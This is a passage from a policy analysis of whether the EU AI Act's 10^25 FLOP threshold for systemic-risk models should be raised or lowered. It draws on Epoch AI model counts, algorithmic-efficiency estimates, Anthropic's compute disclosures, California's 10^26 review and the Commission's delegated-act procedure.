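The remaining option is to combine several measures. Hooker proposed a risk index that would include tests for the specific dangers that worry governments, and would change as those dangers changed. Heim and Koessler suggested pairing compute with evaluations to catch the most capable models, or with user numbers to catch the most widely used. A mixture reduces the chance that one bad measure decides the outcome, but someone has to choose the weights, and companies find it harder to predict the result. Annex XIII of the Act already contains a mixed test, but the Commission applies it case by case, so a provider below 10^25 FLOP cannot work out whether its model will qualify.

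## Has the figure gone out of date, and will the Commission change it?

Critics call the 10^25 FLOP threshold outdated for two different reasons, one that supports raising it and one that supports lowering it. Some want the top tier to contain only the most advanced models, and they want the Commission to raise the figure because developers have trained many more models above it since 2023. Others worry about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Developers need less compute each year to reach any given ability, which is a reason to lower the figure.

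The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is mostly a reason for a higher figure. It compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a model that had high-impact capabilities in 2023 may no longer have them in the legal sense, even though it is no safer. But training efficiency also matters under this definition, because the presumption misses any model that matches the most advanced ones with less than 10^25 FLOP.

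### How many models are above the threshold?

When negotiators agreed on the figure, outsiders knew of two or three models above it. Epoch AI has since published a list, which stops in mid-2025, of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They come from 12 developers, including ByteDance and Huawei in China, Mistral in France and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI could put a number on 25 of the models:

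| Possible threshold | Models at or above it |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 25 |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 16 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 |

The two at the bottom are xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The eight models without a number include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most capable models of mid-2025, so the counts for the higher thresholds may be too low.

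The estimates are rough, and Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI often worked backward from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large could move a model such as Claude 3 Opus, estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold. Another 22 models might exceed the threshold, but Epoch AI was not confident enough to list them. Some developers may also have no duties under the Act for their listed models, because they never placed them on the EU market.

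The number of models above the threshold will probably keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of them would be well behind the leading models at the time, which is the main argument for a higher threshold.

Raising the threshold once, to 10^26 FLOP, would only postpone the problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will exceed that figure by the start of 2027 (plausibly between 10 and 80), and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection assumes that the compute in the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI expected much slower growth in the number of new models using more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, with only about 11 in 2030. A threshold that moved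 with the largest run would therefore keep the systemic-risk tier small.

In December 2023 the threshold was about a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run, Gemini Ultra's, which was an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. By February 2025 the largest known run was Grok-3's, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. To restore the original ratio, the Commission would have had to raise the threshold to about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so it could have adopted the American figure of 10^26.

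### How much less compute does the same ability take?

The argument for a lower threshold depends on algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Efficiency is hard to measure over several years because models outgrow most benchmarks within a few years or even months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to put benchmark difficulty and AI capability on one scale, which makes it possible to compare AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The paper estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of its compute.

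Over the three years from December 2023 to December 2026, the gain compounds to 6^3 = 216. To match a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023, a developer would now need only

10^25 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is less than half of the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, the computing needed to reach the threshold would cost about $32,000 instead of $7 million. A threshold this low would put university groups and hobbyists in the same class as Google, so it could not work as a filter.

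The calculation is also much less certain than it looks, because small errors in the yearly rate compound. A threefold yearly gain would give about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP and a tenfold gain would give 10^22, so plausible-sounding rates give results that differ by a factor of 37.

It also extends the trend to much smaller models. A training run of 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP could, for example, train a model with a billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. Better methods may help large models more than small ones, and a model that small can store far fewer facts than the leading models of 2023, even if it does well on benchmarks. Some of the gain may also come from distillation, in which case somebody still had to train the larger model.

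The more basic weakness is that nobody showed in 2023 that models became dangerous at 10^25 FLOP, so there is no particular reason to preserve the level of capability that 10^25 FLOP produced then. If serious danger began only with models that would have taken about 2 × 10^27 FLOP using 2023 methods, efficiency gains would have brought that requirement down to 10^25 by now, and today's threshold would be in the right place. The sixfold estimate is good evidence that models below any fixed compute threshold become more capable each year, but it can't show where the threshold should be.

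### Would 10^26 miss the leading models?

The argument for 10^26 rests on the assumption that the most advanced models now use far more compute than in 2023. If training compute grew from Gemini Ultra's level at Epoch AI's rate of 4.6 times a year, the largest run in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a threshold at a fifth of that would be about 10^27.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that he attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress and considered training compute an insufficient indicator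 of capability.

The figure apparently includes reinforcement learning done after the main training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cited a clarification to that effect by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. The post also quoted Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. The total under the EU's rules could still be higher if Anthropic left out the compute it used to generate synthetic data.

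In the same LessWrong discussion, another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's word "most" leaves open whether the strongest Claude models used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guessed that they had. OpenAI and Google may also train on a larger scale. The disclosure therefore shows that a company can release frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but not that leading models in general are below that figure.

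That is enough to make a tenfold increase in the threshold risky. The increase would be meant to focus the rules on the most advanced models, but it would exempt some of them. The EU classifies each model separately, so most of the 2026 Claude models would be exempt from the extra duties unless the Commission designated them individually.

The disclosure also suggests that the 10^25 threshold is less out of date than the count of 33 models implies. Inflection-2, an old model trained with about 10^25 FLOP, is nowhere near the frontier today, but a developer using the same compute with better methods in 2026 would get a far better model. If some frontier models took, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be a fifth of their compute, the same fraction as for Gemini Ultra in 2023.

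Anthropic seems to favour 10^25. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., October 2026) covered David Sacks's criticism of a draft American bill that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Anthropic had written the bill. He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Anthropic's compute figures help to explain the choice of threshold, since 10^26 would miss most of its 2026 models. But Sacks has a point about the longer term, because a run of 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper as chips improve, and more start-ups will be able to afford one.

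### California's review of its 10^26 threshold

California uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to determine which companies its law covers. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above that amount, according to the California Department of Technology. One such model is enough to cover the whole company, so Anthropic could remain subject to the law's company-wide duties even if most of its models were below the threshold. The EU classifies individual models, so it would lose more coverage than California does by using the same number.

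California also reviews its definitions on a fixed schedule. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the department's first recommendations to the Legislature, with new ones due annually after that. The department has to consider technological developments, the scientific literature, and national and international standards. It can only recommend a change, whereas the European Commission can make one itself but has no annual deadline.

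California's review is a response to the growing number of companies above the threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes the review as an answer to "scope creep", as cheaper computing and more investment push additional developers over 10^26. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues for updating the definition of "frontier" as companies entering the market become more capable. Both address the problem of a threshold that covers too much, but after Kaplan's disclosure, the department will also have to consider whether 10^26 covers too little.

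### How can the Commission change the figure?

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and allows it to add benchmarks and indicators. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* calls amending the threshold a statutory duty, but the Commission has a lot of discretion because it decides when a change is necessary.

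Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the delegated act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three, but neither can amend the act. If neither objects, the new figure becomes law. A delegated act adopted in early December 2026 would therefore normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, unless both institutions said sooner that they would not object. The Commission has this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal, and either can revoke it at any time.

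Recital 111 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of changes that could justify a new figure, and leaves the Commission to weigh them. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, because a model needs less compute to reach the same capabilities. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to keep the tier small, because more companies can afford large training runs.

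The Commission could get around this conflict by using its power to add benchmarks. It could raise the compute threshold moderately and specify test results that indicate high-impact capabilities, which would help it find efficient models below the new figure. But a fixed score would soon have the same problem as a fixed number of FLOP, since models quickly reach the top scores on most benchmarks. A scale that can include harder tests as they appear, like the one Ho and colleagues built, would last longer.

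### The revision debate since 2025

The Commission began discussing a change in early 2025, after DeepSeek's low-cost models attracted wide attention. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Out-Law that many models had probably exceeded the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the threshold should change over time and be supplemented by benchmarks. He did not say whether it should go up or down, and his first observation supports raising it while his second supports lowering it. According to Out-Law, an increase would fit the Commission's wider effort to cut regulation, while a decrease would acknowledge that DeepSeek had needed less compute.

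Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 to train Mistral Large 2, so even a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have put both models below it.

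Experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the classification. The Act already provides one, but the Commission's guidelines, published that same month, make it hard to use. Making rebuttal easier would help companies whose models are above the threshold but well behind the leading models, and the Commission could do this without exempting any frontier model.

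According to Bertuzzi, the Commission preferred to keep the revision separate from its broader plan to simplify the EU's digital laws. That would have let it change one number by delegated act without opening the whole classification system to new legislative negotiations. It planned to brief the member states at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025, but did not change the figure in the following months.

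In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. If this meant the criteria for designation, the ranking was awkward, because the Commission would need good criteria to identify capable models that fell below a higher threshold.

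In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. Tens of models were about to cross the threshold, and Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. The timing made this conflict worse, because enforcement was due to start in August and providers were preparing to comply using the existing figure.

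The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act* timeline), but the consolidated text of 27 July still contained the 10^25 figure. There is no public sign of a delegated act since then. The Commission has been enforcing the Act. Uuk (2026) reported in November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that the AI Office had presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of technological developments, covering AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

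The Commission seems unlikely to make a large change in either direction soon. Lowering the threshold would bring in more small companies while the Commission is trying to reduce their burdens, and France and Germany would presumably look for allies in the Council to block it. Anthropic has said that some of its frontier models are below 10^26, so raising the threshold to that level would be hard to defend in the Parliament, which insisted in 2023 on binding rules for the most powerful models. Leaving the figure alone is the easiest course. If the Commission does act, a rise to between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 seems more plausible, perhaps with benchmarks added.

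Even that could exempt some leading models, depending on how far below 10^26 they are. The Commission is better placed than outsiders to find out, because providers have to report the compute of each new model above the threshold. It can use those figures to compare possible thresholds.
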